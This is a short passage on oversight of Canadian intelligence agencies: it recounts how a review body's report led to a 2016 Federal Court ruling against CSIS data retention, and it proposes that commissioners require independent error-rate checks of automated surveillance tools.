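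A review body that cannot issue binding orders can still lead a court to make a binding ruling. Canadian judges learned from the annual report of NSIRA's predecessor that CSIS, the country's security intelligence service, had a data analysis centre. The centre had been analysing data about people who posed no threat, and in 2016 the Federal Court ruled that CSIS had kept that data illegally.

Most of these findings are about whether an agency had the right to collect, keep or search data, and none gives a measured error rate for a model. An agency could have a lawful warrant, delete its data on time and still flag the wrong people. The bodies that approve surveillance beforehand could help to get error rates measured without hiring new technical staff. When an agency asks to renew permission for an automated tool, a commissioner could ask for an independent check of a random sample of the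 tool's matches and of the cases it passed over. If the agency can't supply one, the commissioner would at least know that nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong.
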